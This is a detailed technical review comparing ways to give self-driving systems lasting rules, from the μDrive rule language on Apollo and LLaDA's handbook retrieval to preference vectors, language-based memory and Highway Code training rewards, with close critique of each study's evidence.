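*μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language for driving rules and adds it to Apollo 9.0, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo has separate modules for perception, planning and control, and its planner has named settings that a rule can change, such as maximum speed and following distance. A neural controller like Berkeley's has no such settings.

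In μDrive's syntax, a user could write a rule for rain like this:

```
rule "Slow down in rain"
trigger
  always
condition
  is_raining
then
  max_speed(50)
until
  rain_stopped
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes μDrive check whether the rule applies, such as entering a motorway or detecting a pedestrian. Here the trigger is "always", so μDrive checks at every step. If the condition is also true, the action after "then" takes effect and stays in force until the event after "until" occurs.

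Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h when it starts to rain. Apollo doesn't detect the weather, so the researchers added an interface that supplies this information. μDrive checks that the condition is true, activates the rule and sets the maximum speed to 50 km/h. Apollo plans about ten times a second, and in its next cycle it lowers the speeds along the planned path to respect the new limit. The control module then brakes. When the rain stops, μDrive deactivates the rule.

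The user had to define "slow down", here as a speed limit, which makes the rule easy to test. But a speed limit is not quite what an instructor would mean, since a car already travelling at 40 km/h wouldn't slow down. The rule also ends too early, because the conditions listed in the paper include rain but not a wet road. The limit therefore ends when the rain stops, even if the road is still wet.

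The timing of a check can matter too. One of the paper's examples lets a car drive 10 km/h faster on a motorway in Madeira if there is no rain, fog or snow. μDrive checks the weather as the car enters the motorway. Under the formal definition, the rule ends only when the car leaves the motorway, so the car keeps its higher limit even if it starts to rain halfway along.

Passengers can revise or delete a rule during the drive, or override it with a direct command. When two rules conflict, the one that is already active stays in force. Suppose the user adds a limit of 30 km/h for fog. If fog appears while it is raining, μDrive won't activate the fog rule, because the rain rule has already set the maximum speed to 50 km/h. If the fog had come first, the limit would be 30 km/h. The paper also describes a later rule overriding an earlier one, which its formal definition doesn't allow. For speed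 limits, using the lower value would be safer than either approach.

### Tests on Apollo

Wang and colleagues took ten simulated scenes in which Apollo often broke Chinese traffic regulations and ran each one 20 times. Without μDrive, Apollo never complied in seven of the scenes and complied in 20% to 40% of runs in the other three. With μDrive, it complied in every run of all ten. In the scene closest to the wet-road rule, Apollo drove faster than 30 km/h in rain, fog and other bad weather in every run without μDrive and in none with it.

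The researchers got Apollo to comply with ten of the 16 regulations and sub-rules on a longer list. They attribute the six failures to features the simulation didn't support, such as fog lights.

These results show that a rule can change how Apollo drives. They are weaker evidence about long-term rules, because the researchers knew what had to change and chose scenes in which Apollo failed. For conditions that Apollo couldn't detect, such as a congested junction, the researchers gave commands during the scene, which is short-term advice because a person noticed the condition. The researchers also didn't test the rules in ordinary traffic, where a rule could do harm.

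One rule, which limited Apollo to 15 km/h from 100 metres before a junction, had a measurable side effect. In one scene it helped the car obey yellow and red lights, but the car's margin of compliance with the green-light rule fell from 10.7 to 2.0, on a scale where zero or less is a violation.

μDrive took 2 to 6 milliseconds to read a single rule, depending on the rule's length, and 25 milliseconds to read 20 rules. Most actions took effect in the planner after a little over 0.1 seconds on average. Lane changes took about a second because Apollo had to recalculate its route. These figures don't include the time the car needs to brake.

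### A rule as text in a handbook

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented LLaDA, the Large Language Driving Assistant, which is meant to help a car or a tourist drive somewhere new under the local rules. LLaDA takes four inputs, all in words: the current plan, the local handbook, a description of the scene, and any unexpected event.

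In their main example, a driver from California plans to turn right at a red light in New York City, and someone honks.

1. GPT-4, the language model, picks one or two keywords from the plan and the situation.
2. A text search finds the handbook paragraphs that contain those keywords.
3. GPT-4 reads these paragraphs with the plan and the situation, and writes a new plan. The driver should not turn right on red in New York City unless a sign permits it.

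For a driver going the other way, from New York to San Francisco, only the handbook and the location change, and LLaDA instead advises the driver to stop, yield to pedestrians and then turn if no sign forbids it.

The search matches words, so its results depend on which keywords GPT-4 picks. If GPT-4 picked only "honking", the search might return a paragraph about horns and miss the one about red lights. The researchers swapped whole handbooks and did not test rules written by users. A user could presumably add "if the road is wet, slow down" to the handbook, but the rule would affect the plan only if one of the keywords led the search to it.

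A tourist using LLaDA also has to notice that something is wrong and ask for help. In a self-driving car, a vision-language model can describe the scene, and a separate planner turns LLaDA's answer into a path.

Li and colleagues tested this arrangement with GPT-Driver, a planner based on a language model. They trained it on recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston, where people drive on the other side of the road. With LLaDA's guidance, the average distance from the human path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. The test was open-loop, and the researchers report no repeated runs. These small improvements are little evidence that the planner followed any of Boston's rules.

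The LLaDA paper also examined the system's written advice for stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and crossing pedestrians, with 50 examples of each. It found no dangerous advice, and in heavy rain LLaDA always recommended turning on the headlights and slowing down. With no errors in 50 examples, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. GPT-4 probably knew these familiar rules without a handbook, and the test checked only the written advice, so it doesn't show whether a car would have slowed down.

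In a survey, 24 people rated the advice for eight cases after reading the relevant law. They thought the advice strictly followed the law in 70.3% of ratings and found it very or extremely useful in 82.8%. So at least some people found advice useful without being sure it was lawful.

### What each form makes easy

| | μDrive | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The rule sets an exact value, such as 50 km/h | The revised plan is in words, and the planner chooses the speed |
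| Writing a rule | The user needs the syntax and can refer only to supported events and settings | The user writes ordinary sentences |
| Conflicts | An active rule blocks a conflicting one; a direct command overrides both | The paper sets no order of priority, so GPT-4 has to decide |
| What can be audited | The scene, the active rules and the settings at each step | The keywords, the retrieved paragraphs and the new plan, but not how GPT-4 interpreted the paragraphs |

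μDrive is much easier to check. If the car drives too fast in the rain, an engineer can see whether the rule was active and what limit it set, and then look for the fault in either the weather information or the planner. With LLaDA, the engineer can see whether the search found the right paragraph. If it did and the plan is still wrong, there is no further step to inspect.

A μDrive rule is precise, but it covers only cases its author foresaw. A user can't write "if you see a child's toy on the sidewalk, slow down" unless the system reports toys, and the events listed in the paper distinguish little more than pedestrians, vehicles and static obstacles. Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier work that expressed traffic law in formal logic. They argue that the law has too many rules and exceptions, and that engineers would have to start again in each new region. LLaDA can respond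 to any situation that someone can describe. For example, it advised slowing down and leaving plenty of space for a horse-drawn carriage on a rural road in Ontario.

Wang and colleagues say passengers can add rules or give commands when they meet a situation the program doesn't cover. This works only if the passenger is watching and reacts in time. The researchers also planned to have a language model write μDrive rules from a driver's manual. That would save work, but the rules would still lack whatever the manual omits.

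The main objection to LLaDA is that a language model may misread or ignore a rule. Li and colleagues try to reduce this risk by giving GPT-4 only the relevant paragraphs, because irrelevant ones can make its plans worse. They also point to their four safety cases and propose statistical guarantees as future work. They acknowledge that LLaDA is too slow for closed-loop driving and that scene descriptions are sometimes inaccurate. If a description leaves out water on the road, for example, nothing prompts LLaDA to look up the rule for wet roads.

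### Language models as authors of exact rules

A year later, some of the same researchers had a language model write the μDrive rules. In *FixDrive*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 two pictures from a simulated drive, one from the moment Apollo broke a rule or crashed and one from a few seconds earlier. GPT-4 then wrote a μDrive program to stop it from happening again. This took less than 15 minutes and cost about $0.08 per violation. Because GPT-4 writes the program before the next drive, its slowness doesn't matter and a person can read the rules before the car uses them.

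A required output format guaranteed that the programs had valid syntax, but many of them didn't work. The researchers generated 20 for each of eight scenes. All 20 programs for speeding in bad weather worked, because the remedy is obvious, but only 15% of those for a car stuck behind a stationary vehicle did. The programs they selected after testing succeeded in every run. Generating rules and discarding the bad ones therefore takes little effort, provided a simulator can reproduce the problem.

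GPT-4 also wrote unnecessary rules. In one scene, Apollo entered a junction on a green light and hit a vehicle that it should have let pass. The program for this scene sensibly increases the distances Apollo keeps from other vehicles, but a second rule changes where Apollo stops at red lights. A reader can spot and delete that rule.

Sun and colleagues then tested 22 programs in ordinary traffic, using 269 standard Apollo scenarios. The car completed 253 of them with the programs, up from 244 without, and accidents fell from nine to eight. The programs also changed driving in ways unrelated to the original violations. For example, average speed rose on all three maps, which the researchers attribute to faster driving when no one else was nearby.

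Other researchers have made exact rules easier to write. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses language models to translate German and international traffic rules into logical formulas with time limits. This partly answers Li and colleagues' objection about how much work it takes to encode rules, though someone still has to check the translations. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, wrote the UK Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that their system represents internally as code. *AgentSpec* (2025) extends the trigger-condition-action form to language-model agents in general, and its rules can make an agent ask the user before proceeding.

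### Better retrieval, and its limits

The system in *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches state law, city rules, a driver's manual, court cases and driving norms for passages similar in meaning to a description of the scene. The researchers found this more complete than keyword search, which LLaDA uses. GPT-4o then sorts the passages into mandatory rules and safety guidelines and judges each possible action against both.

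In 30 written scenarios based on Boston's rules, retrieval raised the accuracy of these judgements from 82% to 100%. It helped most with unusual local rules. Without the retrieved text, for instance, the model wrongly judged a left turn on red from one one-way street to another to be illegal. The researchers had picked the scenarios by reading the regulations and manual, so the answers were likely to be in the collection. The system was right on 32 of 35 real camera samples.

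Each decision took between 0.67 and 2 seconds, depending on how much explanation the model wrote. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 to 28 metres in that time, so the researchers leave steering and braking to faster software. In their road test, a human drove while the system made decisions in parallel.

*DriveMCP* (Nadiri, Cina and Rad, 2026) made retrieved rules easier to audit. Its driver-assistance system stores a numbered version of each region's traffic code and logs the version and passages used for each piece of advice. When passages conflict, the traffic code outranks the official sign tables, which outrank other guidance. In doubtful cases, the system uses the most cautious limit. One of its rule collections includes speed limits that apply "when wet".

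On simulated routes across a border, the full system committed 0.20 infractions per 10 km, compared with 0.90 when the researchers switched off retrieval. In a separate comparison on the same type of route, just pasting retrieved passages into a language model's prompt reduced infractions from 0.9 to 0.5, while the full system reached 0.2. The full system has other advantages, including weather and vehicle data, so the difference doesn't come from retrieval alone.

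Retrieval also can't make up for poor perception. When the researchers made the system miss 30% of speed-limit signs, infractions rose to 0.8 per 10 km, almost as many as without retrieval. They also warn that outdated rule collections and retrieval errors can cause a car to break the law in new ways. Because they count all kinds of infractions together per kilometre, their figures don't give a compliance rate for any single rule.

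Most of these systems retrieve official rules. *MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also retrieves the driver's own preferences, along with traffic regulations and the vehicle's limits. It only makes suggestions, so a driver who wants gentler braking must still rely on other software or drive the car themselves.

A language model may still misapply the rules once it has them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about traffic rules in simulated scenes. The best, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9% correctly when one rule applied but only 44.2% when one rule required an action and another forbade it. Guessing would score 25%, and human drivers scored over 98%. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-5 pro's score on these conflicts only to 47.4%, so poor vision explains little of the failure. The newest of the 14 models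 date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

Adding retrieved rules raised five smaller models' scores on conflicts by 4 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning on similar questions added another 17 to 24 points, and the best of the five reached 60.2%. A fixed order of priority, like the one in DriveMCP, may therefore settle conflicts better than the model would.

Fine-tuning produces the larger gain, which is a reason to train rules into the model instead. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* does this by fine-tuning driving models with symbolic traffic rules. *Drive My Way* (2026) similarly learns a driver's long-term habits from recordings. In both cases, people can no longer change a rule by editing a line of text.

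## Drive My Way and AD-Memo: long-term preferences and written memory in driving models

Two vision-language-action models from 2026 retain information over time but don't store if-then rules. *Drive My Way*, from the University of California, Riverside, and the University of Michigan, represents a driver's habits as a vector, a list of numbers that the car uses on every drive. AD-Memo, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and NVIDIA, writes short notes about the traffic and reads them back seconds later. Neither model was designed for an instructor's rules, but such a rule needs to last, as the vector does, and to be in plain English, as the notes are.

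### From a questionnaire to a vector

Drive My Way recruited 30 drivers, who filled in a questionnaire about their background, their driving history and why they usually drive. Each then drove the same 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. Software recorded the camera view, the car's motion and the driver's controls five times a second, along with the speed an expert driving program would have chosen.

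One network turns a driver's questionnaire into a vector, z. Another turns a short stretch of driving into a vector, b. Training makes the two similar when they belong to the same person:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^m, b^m)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^j, b^m)/\tau)}$$

Here m is the driver, j runs over all drivers, sim is a similarity between −1 and 1, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when a stretch of driving matches its own driver's questionnaire better than anyone else's. With three drivers and τ = 0.5, similarities of 0.9 for the right driver and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others give a loss of 0.37. If all three similarities are equal, the loss is 1.10.

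After training, the system computes the vector from the questionnaire alone. A new driver therefore gets the style that the model learned to associate with similar answers. In the researchers' main test, it learned these associations from just 25 people.

The vector is an extra input to SimLingo, an existing driving model that also receives the camera image, the route and any instruction. SimLingo's planned path gives a basic action, and an added component slightly adjusts the speed and steering to suit the driver. During training, the system tries four actions for the same moment and raises the probability of those that are closer than average to what the driver did.

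The model could learn to ignore the vector, just as the 2020 Berkeley controller could have ignored its commands. To prevent this, the researchers also train it on one driver's scene paired with the vector of the least similar driver, and rescale the target action by the ratio of the two drivers' averages. If the driver in the scene averages 0.6 on the throttle and the other driver averages 0.3, a throttle of 0.4 in the scene should become a target of 0.2. The paper's formula inverts the ratio, which would give the gentler driver a target of 0.8, but this is presumably a misprint.

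### Adding an instruction to hurry

A passenger can also give a style instruction, such as "I'm in hurry. Pass the parked car quickly." For each scenario, the researchers wrote nine instructions, covering aggressive, neutral and conservative driving at three levels of directness. In this part of the training, the reward is

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

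The safety term is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term is highest at a preferred speed, and the comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. A language model such as GPT-5 proposes the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each instruction and scenario, and experts review them.

The instruction therefore affects what counts as safe. Suppose the car is 20 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 8 metres per second, so they would collide in 2.5 seconds. If the threshold is 3 seconds for a cautious instruction and 2 seconds for a hurried one, the car earns the safety reward only under the hurried instruction.

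The researchers tested the model on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, and ended each route at the first collision.

| Model | Instruction | Average speed (m/s) | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 7.66 | 78.56 | 65.83% |
| SimLingo | Conservative | 7.21 | 78.18 | 65.56% |
| Drive My Way, fixed weights | Aggressive | 7.86 | 82.19 | 70.97% |
| Drive My Way, fixed weights | Conservative | 7.75 | 81.48 | 71.05% |
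| Drive My Way | Aggressive | 7.72 | 79.50 | 67.36% |
| Drive My Way | Conservative | 6.18 | 82.72 | 71.56% |

The instruction changed the average speed by 1.54 metres per second when the weights depended on it, but by only 0.11 when the weights were fixed, even though the thresholds still varied. When told to hurry, the car completed about 4 percentage points fewer routes than under a conservative instruction. Its average speed under the neutral instruction was 6.34 metres per second, almost the same as under the conservative one.

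The instruction shifts the driver's usual style without replacing it. In emergency-braking scenes, an aggressive instruction raised the average speed from 8.06 to 9.58 metres per second with Driver 1's vector and from 4.61 to 4.97 with Driver 2's. Even with the aggressive instruction, Driver 2's car was far slower than Driver 1's car with no instruction. The driving score fell by 11 points for Driver 1 and by 2 for Driver 2. Each type of scenario had only three test routes, so one bad route could account for much of that drop.

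The instruction doesn't change the vector, so someone who wants gentler driving every morning has to keep asking. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, tried to avoid this by keeping a written record of each user's past instructions and feedback, along with descriptions of the scene and the control settings the car used. In trials on a real car, their system reduced the takeover rate by up to 76.9%. But it retrieves old entries by comparing them with a new instruction, so a wet road alone doesn't make it retrieve a passenger's earlier complaint about speed on wet roads.

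### What alignment with a driver meant

Drive My Way measured alignment by how closely the model's driving resembled a particular driver's. It grouped the drivers into clusters based on their recorded driving, gave the model one driver's vector, had it drive test routes, and counted how often its driving fell into that driver's cluster. The score was 0.92 for each of two drivers from the training data and 0.83 for each of two new ones. A rival method that adjusts the balance between speed and comfort scored between 0.25 and 0.58 on the same four drivers. Ten evaluators also compared the model's driving with each driver's own recordings, and their average similarity ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

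A cluster can hold several drivers, so a car can get a perfect score by driving like someone else in the same cluster. If there were only two clusters, random guessing would be right half the time.

Recognising a driver is also easier than predicting what that driver will do. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected everyday recordings from 465 drivers for *DriveDNA*. The vector that best identified drivers did not improve predictions of their next movements. A model that used only the video identified drivers about as well as one that used the car's motion, apparently because it recognised the places where they drove. Drive My Way largely avoids that problem because all its drivers drove the same scenarios. Even so, a car can match a driver's typical speed and following distance and still behave differently at a particular crossing.

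Drivers may not want a car that drives like them, either. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator and later let them ride in simulated cars with different styles, including their own, without telling them which was theirs. The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. On each task, at least 80% chose the style they thought was closest to theirs, but about half or more were wrong about which one that was. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most people also preferred a passive style that adapts to traffic, and many misjudged their own style.

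These results are a reason not to copy people's driving, but they also show a problem with asking people to describe it, because a driver who can't recognise her own style is unlikely to write accurate rules for it. The Drive My Way questionnaire covers her background and experience, and the model infers how closely she follows other cars, so she doesn't have to describe her style herself.

Some habits are too specific for drivers to think of stating. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that drivers consistently corrected their driver-assistance system in a few particular curves but not in similar ones. Schwager and colleagues built a system that learns from these corrections. If a driver presses the accelerator on one stretch of road, the system plans a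 speed there about halfway between its own and the driver's, and the driver can correct it again on the next trip. In a simulator study with 43 people, satisfaction rose and corrections became less frequent. Each stored speed is closer to a rule than a preference vector is, because it applies to a specific location and an engineer can read it, but it won't carry over to a new road.

### Notes at an all-way stop

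AD-Memo deals with much shorter periods. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*, start from the amount of computation that images require. With four cameras, 0.4 seconds of video takes up 3,200 tokens, the units that a language model processes. Four seconds takes up 32,000 tokens, and one of the main calculations then requires about 100 times as much computation. Driving models therefore process very little past video.

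This matters at an all-way stop, where the car that arrives first normally goes first. Once two cars have stopped, a fraction of a second of video can't show which arrived first.

AD-Memo writes a note every 0.4 seconds, as part of the reasoning it produces before planning a path, and receives its earlier notes as input. At an all-way stop, the notes record each car's stage, from "moving towards the crossing" to "passing the crossing". In one example, the notes show that the car on the left arrived 5.2 seconds ago, AD-Memo's own car 4.8 seconds ago and the car ahead 0.8 seconds ago. The model can work out the order of arrival from these notes without storing the video.

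The researchers designed the memory to cover about 10 seconds. They searched more than a million clips for all-way stops where the order of arrival might be unclear, and found 12,394. Another car waited alongside the recording car for 5 seconds or more in fewer than 3% of these, and never for more than 10 seconds.

The model first learned from notes that a program had written using the recorded positions of the cars. It then practised on recorded drives with its own notes, mistakes included. At the end of each clip, it answered a multiple-choice question about the order of arrival. It couldn't see the question while driving, so it had to note anything that might matter. The credit for a note at step j was

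$$G_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n} r_k + 0.5\,q$$

where n is the number of steps, r is higher the closer the planned path is to the human driver's, and q is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A note gets credit for the driving from that moment on, since it can't have affected anything earlier. Nothing in the formula directly rewards waiting one's turn.

The fairest way to judge the notes is to compare the model that uses them with others that had the same two stages of training. One of these had no memory, and another stored its ordinary reasoning about its own actions instead of notes about the scene.

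| Measure on 2,479 test clips | No memory | Past reasoning | AD-Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error (m) | 1.952 | 1.906 | 1.866 |
| Stopped at about the same time as the human | 88.92% | 89.20% | 89.26% |
| Set off at about the same time as the human | 43.76% | 44.88% | 45.01% |
| Failed to stop | 5.21% | 5.31% | 5.26% |
| Answered the question correctly | 35.32% | 45.87% | 51.66% |

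The notes helped the model answer questions much more than they helped it drive. They reduced the path error by about 4%. The model also set off at the right time more often, by just over one percentage point, although setting off is the action that depends most on the order of arrival. Before either stage of training, the model had a path error of 2.351 metres and set off at the right time in 33.74% of cases, so training contributed far more than memory did.

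The model's inaccurate notes were part of the problem. After the first stage of training, it answered 46.0% of questions correctly with its own notes and 89.5% with the program's. It also set off at the right time in 44.7% of cases with the program's notes, compared with 40.7% with its own.

The notes raised the share of correct answers from 57.4% to 65.5% on 9,112 clips of more varied driving, but reduced the path error by only 1%. All of these tests were open-loop, and the human driver in a recording may have waved someone else through or gone out of turn. None of the figures measures how often a model followed the rule that the first to arrive goes first.

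### Using a vector or a note for a wet-road rule

Suppose an instructor wants the car to slow down on wet roads, as she always does. Her preference vector might produce that behaviour, but no number in it represents "wet" or "slow down", so an engineer can't check it clause by clause as he could a μDrive rule. He would have to compare the car's driving on wet and dry roads, as suggested for the 2020 model, with her vector and with other people's. Even then, he wouldn't know which numbers to change to remove that one habit.

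*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the stored preference easier to understand by reducing it to a single driving-style value that the user can set. That value still has no condition attached, so turning it down for wet roads would make the car more cautious on dry ones too.

A note lets the engineer check whether the car detected the water, but a description such as "the road is wet" doesn't require the car to slow down. Descriptions can also mislead. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the notes contained repeated statements that the car had stopped, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model using them to answer questions, wrongly inferred that the traffic light was red. The researchers reduced such errors by training their model on notes that follow the same objects over time and mostly record changes.

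Yan and colleagues acknowledge that some information has to last longer than 10 seconds. A speed limit sign can apply for minutes or hours, and a car travelling at 50 km/h is about 140 metres past it after 10 seconds. They suggest adding a separate buffer for long-term memory but didn't build one. The buffer would have to discard a speed limit when a new one begins. A wet-road rule would have to stay in it permanently but affect the driving only when the recent notes mention water. The all-way-stop results are a reason to test separately whether a stored rule changes the driving, because in those tests the model often had the relevant information in its notes but drove only slightly better.

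## UK Highway Code rules as a training reward

Researchers can also make a rule last by rewarding a driving model for obeying it during training. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) did this with rules from the UK Highway Code, Great Britain's official guide for road users. During training, a program checks the model's actions against the rules, and the model's weights change to favour actions that pass. The model doesn't receive the rules as input when it drives.

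### From the Highway Code to exact checks

The Highway Code leaves much to a driver's judgement. Under Rule 125, drivers should reduce their speed for bends, pedestrians, bad weather and darkness, but the rule gives no figures. Under Rule 126, which is more exact, drivers should leave a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, at least double that on wet roads and up to ten times as much on ice.

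Under Rule H2, in the Highway Code's *Introduction*, drivers should give way to pedestrians crossing or waiting to cross a road the driver is turning into, and must give way to pedestrians on a zebra crossing. The Code uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice, although a court can consider a breach of that advice when deciding who was liable.

Other researchers have found the Highway Code hard to express in software. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* reports a hand analysis of all 307 rules, which found that one rule can need several separate implementations. Sartor and colleagues note that many rules describe how a good driver behaves and that a program may need extra common-sense rules to apply them.

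Dagda and colleagues encoded three checks. For safe speed, they set a threshold for each of four factors and take the lowest:

$$DS = \min(SL_{\text{layout}},\ SL_{\text{users}},\ SL_{\text{weather}},\ SL_{\text{visibility}})$$

DS is the desired speed. If the thresholds were 50 km/h for a bend, 40 for nearby pedestrians, 45 for rain and 60 for visibility, the car would violate the rule by driving faster than 40 km/h. As with μDrive's rain rule, a car already travelling at 35 km/h would comply without slowing down.

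For safe following distance, they multiply a base stopping distance, d, by the largest of four factors, which cover traffic, visibility, road conditions and the vehicle:

$$D = d \cdot \max(f_1,\ f_2,\ f_3,\ f_4)$$

D is the distance the car must keep from the vehicle in front. If the base distance is 25 metres and the factors are 2 for a wet road and 1.5 for fog, D is 50 metres, because only the largest factor counts.

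The yielding check applies in three situations:

- pedestrians are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the car is turning into or out of;
- pedestrians are at a zebra crossing, or pedestrians or cyclists are at a parallel crossing, which has a cycle lane beside the zebra stripes;
- pedestrians are at a light-controlled crossing and the car's light is red.

The car passes if its action starts the required deceleration. It could therefore pass without giving way, by beginning to slow but still reaching the crossing before the pedestrian has left it. The check also gives the Code's "should" and "must" the same weight.

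### How an action gets its score

The driving model is a small vision-language model that outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate an automated driver in CARLA. Reinforcement learning then refined it in these steps:

1. A separate vision-language model, which training leaves unchanged, reads the camera image and marks predicates such as "the road is wet" as true or false.
2. PyReason, a logic engine, uses the predicates to decide which rules are active and what thresholds apply. According to *Machine Learning Model Integration with Open World Temporal Logic for Process Automation* (2025), it also records each step of its inference, so an engineer can see why a rule applied.
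3. The driving model predicts an action, and the training program adds random variation to produce four candidates.
4. A simple motion model, which treats the car as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel, projects where each candidate would take the car and how fast it would be going a short time later.
5. Each rule scores +1 if the candidate satisfies it, −1 if the candidate violates it and 0 if the rule is inactive.

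The reward for a candidate is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a - a^* \rVert^2$$

where n is the number of active rules, s is the score for each of them, n with the subscript "pass" is the number satisfied, a is the candidate's throttle and steering, and a* is what the automated driver did.

If three rules are active and the candidate satisfies two, its scores average (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3. The bonus adds 0.05 × 2/3, for a total of about 0.37. If the candidate's steering matches the automated driver's but its throttle is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the penalty is 0.09 and the reward is about 0.28. A candidate that satisfied all three rules with the throttle at zero would get 1.05 − 0.04, or 1.01.

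The rules therefore have a large effect on the reward. In this example, satisfying the third rule raises the reward by about 0.68, more than the penalty for any throttle difference up to about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training can teach the model to depart from the automated driver's example where that driver breaks a rule. However, the reward doesn't count reaching the destination or driving smoothly, so only the imitation penalty discourages the car from driving very slowly.

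Training then raises the probability of candidates that scored above the average for their group of four. The researchers compared three versions. The most successful, Dr. GRPO, uses each candidate's difference from the group's average. GRPO also divides that difference by the spread of the group's rewards. GDPO standardises the rule score and imitation penalty separately. In all three versions, a rule that every candidate violates has no direct effect on which candidate training favours, because all four lose the same amount.

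### A pass rate that hid a rule nobody obeyed

The researchers collected about 20,000 images from CARLA, in clear and rainy weather, and kept a fifth of them for validation. They ran each reinforcement learning method with three random seeds, starting from the same imitation-trained model, and tested the resulting models on about 3,600 other images. Each rule score in the table is an average over the frames in which that rule was active, so +1 means the car always complied and −1 means it never did.

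| | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Safe distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yielding score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

After imitation training alone, the model passed 92.9% of checks overall but never slowed down when it had to yield. The paper doesn't state how often each rule was active. If the pass rate counts active checks only, the reported figures fit a mix of about 75% speed checks, 24% distance checks and 1% yielding checks. In 1,000 checks, that would give roughly these results:

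| Rule | Active checks | Passed after imitation | Passed after Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 750 | 720 | 750 |
| Safe distance | 240 | 210 | 216 |
| Yielding | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 930 | 976 |

A model that improved as much on speed and distance but still never yielded would pass 966 of the 1,000 checks, or 96.6%. Excluding inactive rules from the compliance rate does not prevent such a misleading score, because a common rule can still outweigh a rare one. Dagda and colleagues noticed the failure because they also reported each rule separately.

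The perfect yielding score probably comes from few frames. If the speed rule applied at most once per image, a 1% share means at most about 50 yielding checks. As in the LLaDA test, 50 checks without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 6%, or higher if many of the frames show the same crossing.

The gain on speed came largely from roads labelled icy, where compliance rose from 43.6% to 100% with all three methods. The researchers attribute the low starting figure to demonstrations that sometimes broke the rules. On wet roads, the imitation-trained model already complied with the speed rule in every frame, so this experiment can't show whether the reward would teach a car to slow down for them.

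The simulation may not have included any ice, though. CARLA's weather settings include rain, wetness and fog but not ice or snow, and the researchers describe their weather as clear or rainy. The model that labels the predicates probably mislabelled some wet or shiny roads as icy. The car then learned to drive slowly on roads the model labelled icy, which may not help on real ice. Because the researchers allowed only one surface label per image, the wet-road figure would also leave out any wet road labelled icy.

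Following distance hardly improved during training, with violations varying between 8% and 16% and showing no clear trend. Dagda and colleagues suggest that the task is harder because the right gap keeps changing with traffic and road conditions. The short projection may be another reason. If a car is 20 metres behind a lorry and needs to be 40 metres behind it, braking at 3 metres per second squared for half a second opens the gap by less than half a metre. All four candidates then fail the distance rule, so the rule does not favour the one that brakes.

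Even the small gain may reflect only a few frames. The distance scores before rounding are 0.7468, 0.7848 and 0.7975, which match, to four decimal places, 20, 17 and 16 violations in 158 checks. A multiple of 158 checks would also fit, but if there were 158, the best methods had only four fewer violations than the imitation-trained model.

### Whether the rules caused the improvement

To find out what each rule contributed, the researchers retrained the Dr. GRPO model, leaving a different rule out of the reward each time. The table shows violation rates.

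| Rules in the reward | Yielding | Safe speed | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without yielding | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without safe speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without safe distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

The paper concludes that each rule mainly improves the behaviour it describes. The distance results support this, since distance violations rose clearly only when the distance rule was removed. The yielding results don't, because removing the speed rule while keeping the yielding rule raised yielding violations to 5.4%, almost as much as removing the yielding rule did.

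The 6.1% violation rate is more surprising, because it suggests that a model with no reward for yielding obeyed the rule in about 94% of cases, while the imitation-trained model violated it every time. The 6.1% and 100% rates may not be directly comparable, because the paper's tables don't fully agree. For example, a distance score of 0.80 implies violations in about 10% of active frames, but the ablation table gives 5.9% for the same method. Still, 6.1% can hardly be a share of all the test images if yielding was required in only about 1% of checks.

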